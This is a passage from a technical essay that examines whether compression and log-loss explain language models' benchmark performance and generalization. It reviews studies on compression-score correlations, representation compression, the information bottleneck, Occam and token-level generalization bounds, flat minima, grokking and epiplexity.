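| Prequential code | No, it depends on the losses throughout training | Yes, if one model learned faster |
| Kolmogorov complexity of the text | No, the loss plus the length of the model gives only an upper limit | No, it is a property of the text |
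| Lossy compression | Only the total amount of mismatch, given the source | Yes, if the models lose different information |
| Compression of internal representations | No, researchers have to measure activity inside the network | Yes |

The entry for lossy compression follows Cho's *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, which counts any mismatch between the true distribution of texts and the model's distribution as loss. The log-loss averaged over the source determines the size of this mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but not which texts the model makes too likely or too unlikely.

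A lookup table shows what passing the test would involve. Millière and Buckner recall a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up replies that its programmers wrote in advance. A similar table could store the probabilities that a good language model gave at each position in one test text. The table and the model would have the same loss on that text. But the table takes more bits to write down than the text does, so its two-part code is longer than the text, and the minimum description length principle correctly favors the model for any new text. The lookup table can be rejected without a theory, so the more interesting cases are pairs of trained networks whose difference is not obvious beforehand.

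The view could also pass too easily, because its advocates can choose among several quantities. They can point to the two-part code if the smaller of two models generalizes better, or to the prequential code if the larger one does, since that code may be shorter if the larger model learned faster. A success counts only if they chose the quantity before seeing the result.

What counts as the model also matters. *Agentic System as Compressor* notes that existing measurements cover the bare model, while many people now run models inside systems that supply tools, feedback and several rounds of interaction. A model with a calculator can do more, although its log-loss on a fixed text is unchanged. The 2026 paper extends the compression measure to the whole system, so it measures something other than next-token loss.

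One can object that the equal-loss test is too strict. Perhaps we need to explain why low loss brings so much ability, and a theory might do that without distinguishing between models that have the same loss. Physics has similar explanations. The temperature of a gas reflects the average energy of its molecules' motion, and this explains why heating a sealed can raises the pressure, since faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. The explanation works even though it doesn't distinguish between two cans at the same temperature.

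I think the objection is partly right, but the precedent is less helpful to it than it looks.

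## Do models that compress better also perform better?

Log-loss could explain ability if models with equal loss were about equally able, whoever built them and whatever text they learned from. Temperature explains gas pressure in this way, because it determines the pressure of a given number of molecules in a given space almost regardless of which gas they form. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 models and found that their test scores fall close to a straight line when plotted against code length.

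### Thirty-one models and one line

All 31 were base models, with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, from developers including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Nineteen were general-purpose models, nine specialized in code and three in mathematics. For each of three areas, Huang and colleagues chose several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and 98 to 131 million characters of related text. The text was the newest they could get, from June to October 2023, so the models were less likely to have trained on it.

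| Area | Text to compress | Benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 | −0.935 |
| Coding | Python code from GitHub | 3 | −0.937 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Mathematics papers | 4 | −0.953 |

Every model saw at most 1,900 tokens of context, because models that can read longer passages would otherwise have had an advantage in compressing documents but not in answering short test questions. If the correlation were −1, every model would lie exactly on a straight line, with higher scores for fewer bits per character. For the average of all 12 benchmarks, the correlation was −0.93, and scores typically lay about 3 percentage points from the line.

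"Log-loss predicts benchmark scores" would describe the same graph. The result was still a discovery, because earlier researchers had found the link only within a single training run or family of models, and models from rival companies could have fallen on different lines.

The paper's tables also show that models with nearly equal loss can score very differently. Yi-6b compresses mathematics papers to 0.483 bits per character and Falcon-40b to 0.482. Their average scores are fairly close, at 28.0% and 25.5%, although Falcon has more than six times as many parameters. Deepseek-coder-1.3b and Falcon-40b also compress Python code about equally well (0.316 and 0.320), but Deepseek-coder scores 32.0% and Falcon 20.7%. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek trained its coding models on private data resembling the benchmarks, but they couldn't check.

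Huang and colleagues had better evidence for a similar problem in mathematics. Three Qwen models scored above the fitted line, so they looked at the least probable fifth of the tokens in each benchmark question. If a model gives even those tokens a high probability, it was probably trained on the question. The Qwen models did so on two benchmarks, and Huang and colleagues left them out of the fit. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means that the line holds only for models that were not trained, deliberately or by accident, on the test questions.

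The correlation also depends on which text is compressed. Scores on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, had a correlation of −0.890 with compression of web pages and −0.930 with compression of textbooks. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between mathematics scores and compression of web pages, and between knowledge scores and compression of code. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) compares models trained on two different web collections. At a given loss on web text, the two groups of models appeared equally good at a common-sense benchmark, but when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, one collection appeared much better than the other.

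### Does scale explain both?

Larger models that train for longer have lower loss and higher scores, so scale alone might produce the correlation. Comparing models of the same size in the published tables partly tests this. Among the ten models with 6 to 7 billion parameters that took the coding tests, the correlation between bits per character and average score is −0.96. In the knowledge area, it is −0.81 for the seven models of that size, and −0.67 without Mistral-7b, which did unusually well. Parameter count therefore can't be the whole explanation. But several of the ten coding models had trained mainly on code, which would both lower their loss on code and raise their coding scores. Huang and colleagues did not adjust for training data or the amount of computation.

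Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, separated these factors by experiment. They trained models from scratch, changing one part of the setup at a time. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), they compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The relationship between the two losses stayed the same when they changed the model's size, its context length or the settings of the training algorithm. It shifted only a little when they changed the tokenizer or the architecture, and a lot when they changed the training data.

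For models trained on the same data, a developer who knows a model's loss on general text learns little more about its loss on benchmark answers from its size. When the training data differ, models with the same loss on general text can have different losses on benchmark answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained one Llama model of 417 million parameters on web pages selected for their educational value and another on a general crawl of the web. Both had an average loss of 3.58 across five collections of text, but on the benchmark answers the first had a loss of 4.04 and the second 4.78. MMLU accounts for more than four fifths of that difference.

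The two models had equal loss only on average. The first had a lower loss on educational pages (2.90 against 3.29), and the second on the general crawl. It makes sense that the model that predicts educational writing better also does better on exam answers. But the difference comes from the training data the developers chose, and knowing that both models minimize code length would not have helped anyone predict it.

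### Newer code models

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tested newer code models in the original setup, with its three Python benchmarks, and found no clear correlation between compression and benchmark scores. They suspected that the scores were unreliable. Some base models answer a programming task with a placeholder such as "todo", or in a format that the marking program can't read. Others have already been trained to answer questions, because their developers mixed questions and answers into the training text.

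Xuyang and colleagues therefore assembled benchmarks in several programming languages that covered writing, repairing and explaining code and predicting what it does. They also gave every model brief extra training on 4,995 examples in the expected format, stopping when almost no answers were empty. On one benchmark, this reduced StarCoder2-3B's empty answers from 136 to 1.

With these changes, bits per character again correlated strongly (−0.956), but with the *logarithm* of the score. The score itself then follows a curve, on which each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor. If saving 0.05 bits per character raises a model's score from 20% to 30%, saving another 0.05 raises it to 45%. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier researchers saw a straight line because they looked at only one end of this curve.

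The evidence for the curve is weaker than the correlation suggests. The typical error is 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the straight line, but we can't compare these directly because the first is an error in the logarithm of the score and the second is an error in the score itself. Neither the curve nor the line can continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%. The correlation returned only after the researchers changed the benchmarks, trained the models further and put the scores on a new scale. Even then, the fit was worse for repairing code than for writing it, and worse for the database language SQL than for Python.

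Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with general-purpose models from 2026. *Agentic System as Compressor*, from June of that year, still cites Huang and colleagues for the link between compression and performance. The closest study, *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025), tests 56 open models and reports that its measure correlates with benchmark scores. The measure is the number of bits a model saves per token, minus a constant, divided by the logarithm of the computation it uses. The result depends heavily on how much text the tokenizer packs into each token. On a mixed collection of text, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B compress to about 8.6%, 8.5% and 8.7% of the original size. Their information capacities are 0.178, 0.205 and 0.229, so GLM-4-9B has the highest value even though it compresses the text least.

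### Accuracy and confidence

Log-loss depends on how much probability a model gave to the right answer, while most benchmark scores depend only on whether the model chose it. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right with an average log-loss of 0.74 bits per question. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.01 on the tenth. It gets one wrong, but its average log-loss is only 0.68 bits, so it compresses the answers better than the more accurate model.

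Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) analyze this trade-off between confidence and accuracy in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the log-loss in bits per token, so the two rank models in the same order. They show that choosing the model with the lower perplexity does not always select the more accurate one. They also prove that if a Transformer of the kind they study predicts a sequence accurately and confidently, there is another that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity.

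A model's code length can also change while its answers stay the same. Developers can sharpen or flatten a model's probabilities with a setting called temperature, which doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. Yuan and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised the loss of Qwen3-8B-Base from 2.87 to 3.17 bits per token. A benchmark that uses only the top-ranked token at each position would give both versions the same score, although the version at 0.7 needs about 10% more bits.

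*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) shrank models for financial work, either by storing the weights less precisely or by removing some of them, and measured their perplexity on Wikipedia text. The models' ranking by perplexity matched their ranking on document classification, but not on questions involving numbers. A method called GPTQ gave better perplexity than its rival AWQ, but worse answers on all the numerical tests.

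### Why post-trained models drop out

Huang and colleagues excluded post-trained models because these no longer predict arbitrary text. Yuan and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at compressing ordinary text, with the largest losses in recent models trained with elaborate reinforcement learning. *BehaviorBox* (2025) likewise found that models post-trained on human feedback had higher perplexity than their base versions.

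Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, shows how large this effect can be and how hard it is to draw the boundary. Its developer, ByteDance, released one base model trained with artificial examples of instructions and one trained without them. By Yuan and colleagues' figures, the two models' code lengths differ by about 0.002 bits per token, yet the one trained with the examples did better on some benchmarks. This is close to a natural comparison of models with equal loss, and the difference in training data explains the difference in scores. The post-trained version needs about 0.6 more bits per token than the base model, which needs 2.6, even though developers post-train models to make them more useful.

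If researchers added post-trained models to the graph, many would therefore lie well above the line, with longer codes and higher scores. Leaving them out is fair in a study of what next-token training achieves. Huang and colleagues also cite the common belief that most of a model's ability comes from its first stage of training, and Yuan and colleagues add that a base model's loss still helps predict how well its post-trained version will do. But average loss may not be the right quantity for that prediction. According to the coverage principle, the post-trained model's success depends on whether the base model gives good answers enough probability to be found during later training.

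### Compression inside the network

Other researchers look for compression in the network's internal representations. At each layer, a Transformer represents every token by a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, started from a measure of how small a volume these vectors occupy:

$$C = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{d} \log \lambda_d,$$

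where $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the vectors along direction $d$. The more tightly the vectors cluster, the higher $C$ is.

They tested 18 models, six from each of three families, and compared their ranking by $C$ with their ranking by average benchmark score. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely. Within families, the correlation was 0.829 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, 0.886 for Llama 3 and 1.000 for OPT, an older family from Meta. Across all 18 models, it was only 0.445 (0.482 in another of the paper's tables), while the correlation between $C$ and model size was 0.935. $C$ mostly tracks size, and size is a good guide to ability only among models built in similar ways.

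Zang and colleagues trace the problem to directions in which the vectors hardly vary. For vectors with two directions and a total variance of 1, $C$ is 1 bit if each direction has half the variance. If the split is 0.99 and 0.01, $C$ rises to 3.3 bits, nearly all of it from the direction with variance 0.01. They call this "compression hacking" and propose three corrected measures, which correlate with ability at 0.917 to 0.965 across all the models.

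The corrected measures probably no longer measure compression. One of them, $-\sum_d \lambda_d \log \lambda_d$, is an entropy, which is highest when the variance is spread evenly over all directions. It gives 1 bit for the even split and 0.08 bits for the uneven one, reversing the original order. The more capable models in this sample had more evenly spread vectors, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that more capable models compress more.

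### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck gives a more principled account of what a network should discard. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced it in 2000 as a form of rate-distortion theory. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the thing to predict and $Z$ the network's representation of the input. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits that the representation reveals about the input, and $I(Y;Z)$ is the number it reveals about the thing to predict. The best representation minimizes

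$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit of prediction is worth. Suppose the input is one of four equally likely words, two nouns and two verbs, and that nouns and verbs strictly alternate. A representation that identifies the exact word holds 2 bits about the input. One that records only "noun" or "verb" holds 1 bit and predicts the next part of speech just as well, so it is the better compression.

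In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks learn in two phases. In the fitting phase, $I(Y;Z)$ rises as the network learns to predict. In the compression phase, $I(X;Z)$ falls as the network discards irrelevant detail, which they expected to make it generalize well. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks that recognize handwritten digits.

*Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes two objections from 2019. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that the compression phase can result from the function that the network's units apply to their inputs. For example, a function that levels off turns many different large inputs into nearly the same output, so the network appears to discard information. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks don't necessarily need to compress to generalize.

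Part of the difficulty is measuring compression. If a network calculated with perfect precision, different inputs would nearly always produce slightly different vectors, so strictly speaking no information would be lost. The amount of compression researchers find therefore depends on how coarsely they group similar vectors. In transformers, each layer also adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that these residual connections tend to hinder compression, and that even late layers hold very rich information.

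### Two phases in large models

Conklin and colleagues looked for the two phases in large language models. They scale each token's vector to length 1 and compare its direction with 100 random reference directions. This gives the vector a probability for each reference direction, with the nearest ones getting the most. Averaging over all tokens gives a distribution for the layer, whose entropy shows how widely the vectors spread. The researchers then repeat the calculation for vectors that share a label $x$, such as all occurrences of the word "bank". With $H$ for the entropy averaged over layers,

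$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - \sum_x P(x)\,H(Z \mid x), \qquad \text{optimality} = \frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}.$$

If the vectors for "bank" lie much closer together than vectors in general, the representation contains a lot of information about which word was the input. They calculate $I(Y;Z)$ in the same way, using the text that follows as the label. In the example with nouns and verbs, optimality is 0.5 for the representation that stores the exact word and 1 for the one that stores only the part of speech.

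They applied this to checkpoints of OLMo2, an open family of models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the output rose first. Then, as the log-loss began to level off, information about the input fell and optimality increased. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter model completed only the first phase and then drifted away from the optimum. In Pythia, another open family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model showed compression but the larger 6.9-billion-parameter model did not. Conklin and colleagues point out that Pythia was trained on far less text, so its larger model may not have finished the first phase. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result.

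The claim that training leads to "optimal" compression depends on approximations. Most long passages occur only once in any sample, so the researchers used one to four tokens as a label instead of the whole preceding context, although the models read up to 512 tokens in these experiments. They also couldn't compute the true optimum for large vocabularies, so they used a simpler upper limit, $I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z)$, which may be impossible to achieve.

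Longer labels can raise optimality even if the model is no better. If every four-token label occurred only once, each would identify a single vector, whether it came from the text before or after. The two estimates would then be equal, and optimality would be 1 for any model. Conklin and colleagues find higher optimality with longer labels, and they warn that their four-token estimates are noisy. The single-token results avoid this problem, but they leave out most of what makes a language model better than a table of word pairs.

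They compare those single-token results with ability, measured by the average score on six benchmarks, across 47 models from six families. Models that retained less information about the input scored somewhat higher (a correlation of −0.38), while information about the output had no clear relationship with the score (0.08). Optimality had a correlation of 0.52 with the score. Models from the same family resemble one another, so these 47 provide less evidence than 47 independent models would. The comparison also doesn't hold log-loss constant, so we can't tell from it whether optimality predicts anything that the loss doesn't.

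A different quantity, preference information, predicted the scores better. Conklin and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that human raters preferred and one that they rejected, and measured how much information a model's representations carry about which answer was preferred. This measure had a correlation of 0.76 with the average score. Its correlation with a test of following precise instructions was 0.39, compared with 0.07 for optimality. Part of the reason may be that raters often prefer the correct answer, so a model that separates preferred answers from rejected ones may be separating right from wrong. Post-training increased preference information in the Llama models and in Gemma 3 but barely changed how much the models retained about their input. It changed which information they kept, which the total amount of compression doesn't measure.

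## Does compression explain generalization?

A model generalizes when it performs well on data outside its training set. Low training loss does not guarantee this, as Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. In one experiment, they assigned random labels to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and trained standard image classifiers on them. The networks learned the random labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. When trained on the true labels, the same networks fitted the training set almost perfectly and also classified most new images correctly.

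The architecture, training method and training loss were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference, but description length might. Anyone with the images and a network that memorized their random labels can recover the labels by running the network on the images. The network must therefore contain at least as much information as the labels, which is 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. A network trained on the true labels could have a much shorter description, because those labels depend on what is in the images.

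### The Occam bound

The Occam bound turns this idea into a guarantee. It has the same form as Zakerinia and colleagues' theorem about related tasks but covers a single task. It is named after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we choose a code that describes each possible model $h$ in $L(h)$ bits. Let $\hat{R}(h)$ be the model's error rate on $n$ independent training examples and $R(h)$ its error rate on new ones.

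For a single model picked in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of $R(h)$ exceeding $\hat{R}(h)$ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. But training picks the model after seeing the data, and among billions of candidates some will fit the examples by luck. We therefore need a guarantee that covers all the candidates at once. If we accept a total failure probability of $\delta$, we can give each model a share of $\delta \cdot 2^{-L(h)}$. No code is the beginning of another, so these shares add up to at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to a model's share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

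$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 100 million examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a model that fits in a million bits has an error rate on new data at most 0.06 above its training error. For a model that needs a billion bits, the limit on that gap is 1.9, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. For the memorizing network, with 166,000 bits and 50,000 examples, the limit is 1.07, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee despite the network's perfect training score.

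The bound uses information that the training loss lacks, so it does more than restate how the model was trained. A short code guarantees a small gap between training and test performance, but failing to find one doesn't show that the gap is large, since a shorter code may exist.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* tests whether description length tracks the generalization gap in practice. It estimates a network's description length from its prequential regret, which is the prequential code length of the training labels minus their code length under the finished network. It reports a correlation of 0.92 between the regret and the gap in loss across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings. For another measure, an estimate of how much the weights reveal about the training data, the correlation was 0.25.

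That correlation is less surprising given that the regret consists largely of losses on new data, recorded when the training set was smaller. Networks that predict new images badly halfway through will often do so at the end. The experiments covered only image classifiers, not language models.

### Guarantees for language models

The bound is difficult to apply to a language model because log-loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a text are not independent examples. Log-loss is unlimited because a model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) limited it by mixing a small share $\alpha$ of random guessing into the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the loss on any token is then at most $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ bits. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with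 a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a share of 1% limits the loss to about 22 bits per token.

Lotfi and colleagues dealt with the second difficulty by counting whole documents as examples. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so only a very short model description gives a useful bound. They therefore trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch but let its weights vary only within a small, randomly chosen space. The model's description is mainly its position in that space, since a random seed reproduces everything else.

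A generalization bound guaranteed that one language model's loss would be at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. It was the first guarantee for a language model that beat guessing. But the model's actual loss on new text was 10.53 bits, and its output was often ungrammatical. The same architecture trained in the normal way had a loss of only 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76 bits, which is uninformative because even random guessing does better.

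In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) then found a way to count tokens as examples, which allows much longer model descriptions. They could now use ordinary pretrained models, compressed only by rounding the weights.

| Model | Examples counted | Guaranteed loss, in bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
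| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, restricted training | Documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, rounded weights | Tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, 2 bits per weight | Tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters, 2 bits per weight | Tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

For comparison, the best bound for a table of short token sequences was about 10.5 bits, so the bounds for GPT-2 reflect more than which words tend to follow others.

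The token-level guarantee covers only how well the model would predict new next tokens if the source of the text produced them after the same contexts that occurred in the data. It still rules out simple memorization, because many contexts allow a wide range of continuations. The guarantee is weaker for the larger Llama, although that model predicts text better, because the penalty grows with the square root of the length of the model's description. The larger model's description is ten times as long, so its penalty is about three times as large.

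Developers would like guarantees that improve with size, since performance does. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Apart from a small allowance for rounding the weights, their bound is

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; C \ln V + (\Sigma + \sqrt{2})\sqrt{C}, \qquad C \approx \frac{L \ln 2}{D},$$

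where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. For a typical model with three bits per weight, they put the gap at no more than 2.6 bits per token. They also evaluated the bound for Pythia models at four bits per weight, and it improved as the models grew.

### Larger models with shorter codes

Counting a fixed number of bits per weight can overstate how much information a large network contains, because the network may not use all its capacity. For example, a network with billions of random weights and almost no training can be described very briefly by the seed for the weights and the few examples it trained on. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) exploits this by encoding the training process.

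They use two networks, a teacher that trains on real text and a student that the code describes. At each step, the student generates numbered candidate passages from a random seed that sender and receiver share. The sender picks one so that, over many picks, the passages look like samples from the teacher, and the student trains on it. Only the number of the chosen passage goes into the code. The receiver has the same student and the same seed, so the number is enough to regenerate the passage and repeat the training step. If $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the student's and the teacher's distributions at step $t$, the total length is approximately

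$$L \approx \sum_t KL(Q_t \,\|\, P_t).$$

Steps at which the two networks nearly agree cost almost nothing, however unpredictable the text is.

The resulting codes use roughly one bit per parameter for models with 20 training tokens per parameter. With GPT-2's vocabulary, going from four bits per parameter to one lowers the term $C \ln V$ in the bound above from 2.2 bits per token to 0.5. Qiu and colleagues also trained on the same 100 million tokens many times. Training loss kept falling, but the code grew faster than the loss fell, and the guarantee was best after about one pass through the data. The bound predicted the gradual overfitting that followed.

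Their most interesting result is that larger networks reached a given loss with shorter codes, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. So did larger groups of networks whose predictions the researchers averaged. A larger network learns more from each token, so the sender has to transmit less before the network reaches the target loss. The equal-loss test requires this kind of difference, and a theorem shows that, for the same training loss and amount of data, a shorter code gives a better guarantee.

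The bounds don't explain why training finds compressible models. Next-token loss rewards a short encoding of the text but doesn't penalize the length of the model. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the loss curve gives evidence that a model contains little information but doesn't explain why. The curve could have had a different shape. Lotfi and colleagues found that their best guarantees were slightly tighter for larger GPT-2 models than for the smallest, and wrote in 2023 that the mechanism was unclear.

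### Equal loss, different transfer

A language model's loss on new text from the same sources as its training text is also nearly the same as its training loss, because developers typically show it most of that text only once or a few times. This small gap between training and test loss needs less explaining than the model's ability to do tasks other than predicting text, which impresses people more. The Occam bound doesn't apply to those tasks unless they come from the same distribution as the training examples.

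Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared models whose loss was as low as possible. No one knows the lowest possible loss for real text, so they generated artificial text from three sources whose true probabilities they could calculate: a random grammar, a simpler statistical process with hidden states, and an existing language model. Their models learned to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. To measure transfer, they either trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations (a linear probe) or trained the whole model further on a new task.

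They found three ways to change transfer to new tasks while the loss stayed almost constant. Accuracy on new tasks kept rising when they continued training after the loss had levelled off. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with the same loss, by 6.9 percentage points on text from the random grammar. They also added a training objective designed to reduce transfer without raising the loss. The table gives the results for two tasks that involve recovering the grammatical structure of a sentence.

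| Model of the grammar's text | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table in the last row predicts perfectly but transfers worst. A network that learns the grammar has to represent something about sentence structure to make its predictions, and a simple classifier can use that representation. The lookup table's true probabilities depend on the same structure, but it is harder for the classifier to use in that form.

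The property that tracked transfer was flatness. A model sits at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss. Liu and colleagues measured this with the trace of the Hessian, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, which adds up the curvature of the loss along every weight. If we add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each weight, the expected increase in loss is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

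so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum. On a third task, the normal model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the spoiled one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The trace also fell as models grew and as training continued.

Liu and colleagues offer a reason why training tends to reach flat minima. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect language model has a loss above zero, and each batch still changes the weights. They prove that these changes slowly move the weights towards flatter regions. The proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent with a very small step size, whereas the experiments used AdamW, a more complex method. The result still partly answers the question that the Occam bound leaves open, provided that flatness is related to compression.

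### Is flatness a form of compression?

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in *Flat Minima* (1997) that compression explains generalization. If the loss hardly changes when we disturb a weight, we can store that weight with fewer digits. By the formula above, the normal model in Liu and colleagues' comparison tolerates noise about 1.55 times as large as the spoiled model does. If the two models' weights are of similar size, the normal model would need about 0.64 fewer bits per weight, which would save about 19 megabytes for a network of 235 million parameters.

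Flatness limits description length only if we also take the size of the weights into account. Suppose a unit multiplies a positive input by $w_1$ and the result by $w_2$. It returns its input unchanged when $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, and also when $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. For a squared error, the trace is proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so it rises from 2 to 100.01. But each weight still needs the same number of significant digits, because the error we can allow in it has grown or shrunk by the same factor as the weight itself. Laurent Dinh and colleagues (2017) used rescalings of this kind to show that sharp minima can generalize as well as flat ones.

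In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the flattest model does have a simple description. The text consists of matching brackets, and the model has to fill in a missing one. It can count left and right brackets with two units whose weights are all 1 or all −1, or it can combine many units with random weights. Both solutions predict perfectly. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution transfers to counting mismatched brackets in arbitrary strings.

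The compression view has more trouble explaining the result as a whole. The Occam bound limits the difference between training loss and loss on new text, but the models in these experiments already have the same loss on new text. A shorter description would only guarantee something about that shared loss, so the improvement in transfer needs another explanation.

Measures of description length give conflicting results in these cases too. At equal loss, larger models have shorter requential codes, which fits their better transfer. But the requential code can only get longer as training continues, because every step adds to the message, while Liu and colleagues found that transfer improved. A code based on rounding the weights could get shorter over the same period, because the minimum became flatter. Qiu and colleagues consider it a flaw that their code doesn't subtract forgotten information,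 so a better code may remove the conflict. Until then, anyone who credits compression for these results has to specify which code they mean.

### Grokking and efficient circuits

Delayed generalization, or "grokking", provides a test in which the training loss hardly changes. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on tasks such as addition modulo a prime, which works like adding hours on a clock. The networks soon answered every training example correctly but failed on examples held out of training. After many more passes through the training examples, they began to answer the held-out ones correctly too.

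To explain this, Vikrant Varma and colleagues propose in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023) that the network contains two competing circuits, groups of weights that produce an answer together. One circuit memorizes the training examples, and the network learns it faster than the other, which implements the general rule. Training also includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. They call a circuit efficient if it can strongly favor the right answers with small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient, the penalty gradually shifts the network from memorizing to using the rule.

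A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for every additional example, while the general circuit needs weights of the same size however many examples there are, so there should be a critical size of training set at which the two are equally efficient. From this, Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already learned the rule would lose it if they continued training it on fewer examples than the critical size. They also predicted that, near the critical size, some networks would generalize late and only partly. They tested for both effects, which they called "ungrokking" and "semi-grokking", and found them.

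We can make much the same argument in bits. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible sums, and storing one answer takes log₂ 113, or 6.8 bits. Suppose the general rule takes 10,000 bits to encode as network weights. A table of 1,000 answers is then shorter than the rule, and a table of 3,000 is twice as long as the rule. The two are the same length at about 1,470 answers. The minimum description length principle would also favor memorizing below a critical size and the rule above it.

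But efficiency in Varma and colleagues' account is weight size, not description length. The two coincide under one particular code, which assumes that weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Storing a weight $w$ then costs

$$\frac{w^2}{2\sigma^2 \ln 2} + \text{a constant}$$

bits, where the constant depends on the precision. With precision fixed, a smaller sum of squares means a shorter code. If the precision can vary, the measures separate. A weight of 0.1374926 is almost the same size as one of 0.14 but takes more digits to write down.

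The successful predictions therefore came from the account based on weight size, and they support the compression view only to the extent that weight size and description length agree in these networks. There is some evidence that they do. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), Branton DeMoss and colleagues estimated how far they could compress networks during training, and found that complexity rose as the networks memorized and fell as they generalized. However, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2023) produced grokking in a small network without weight decay, so grokking doesn't require an explicit penalty on large weights. A decisive experiment would compare circuits for which weight size and description length predict that the network will use different ones.

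### Epiplexity

The Occam bound favors models that contain little information. Yet a model that has absorbed almost nothing from its data is unlikely to be much use for anything else. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to measure how much there is to absorb. For data $X$ and a limit $T$ on computing time, let $P^*$ be the program that gives the shortest two-part code:

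$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\; \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(X)] \,\big\}.$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and $P$ ranges only over programs that run within the time limit. The epiplexity of the data is $|P^*|$, the part of the code that describes the model. The rest, $\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P^*(X)]$, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to an observer with that much computing time.

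Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They train networks of various sizes for various lengths of time and estimate the information in each from the area between its loss curve and its final loss. Among the networks that stay within the time limit, they select the one with the shortest total code. Requential coding gives a more rigorous figure for the model's code length but takes two to ten times as long to compute.

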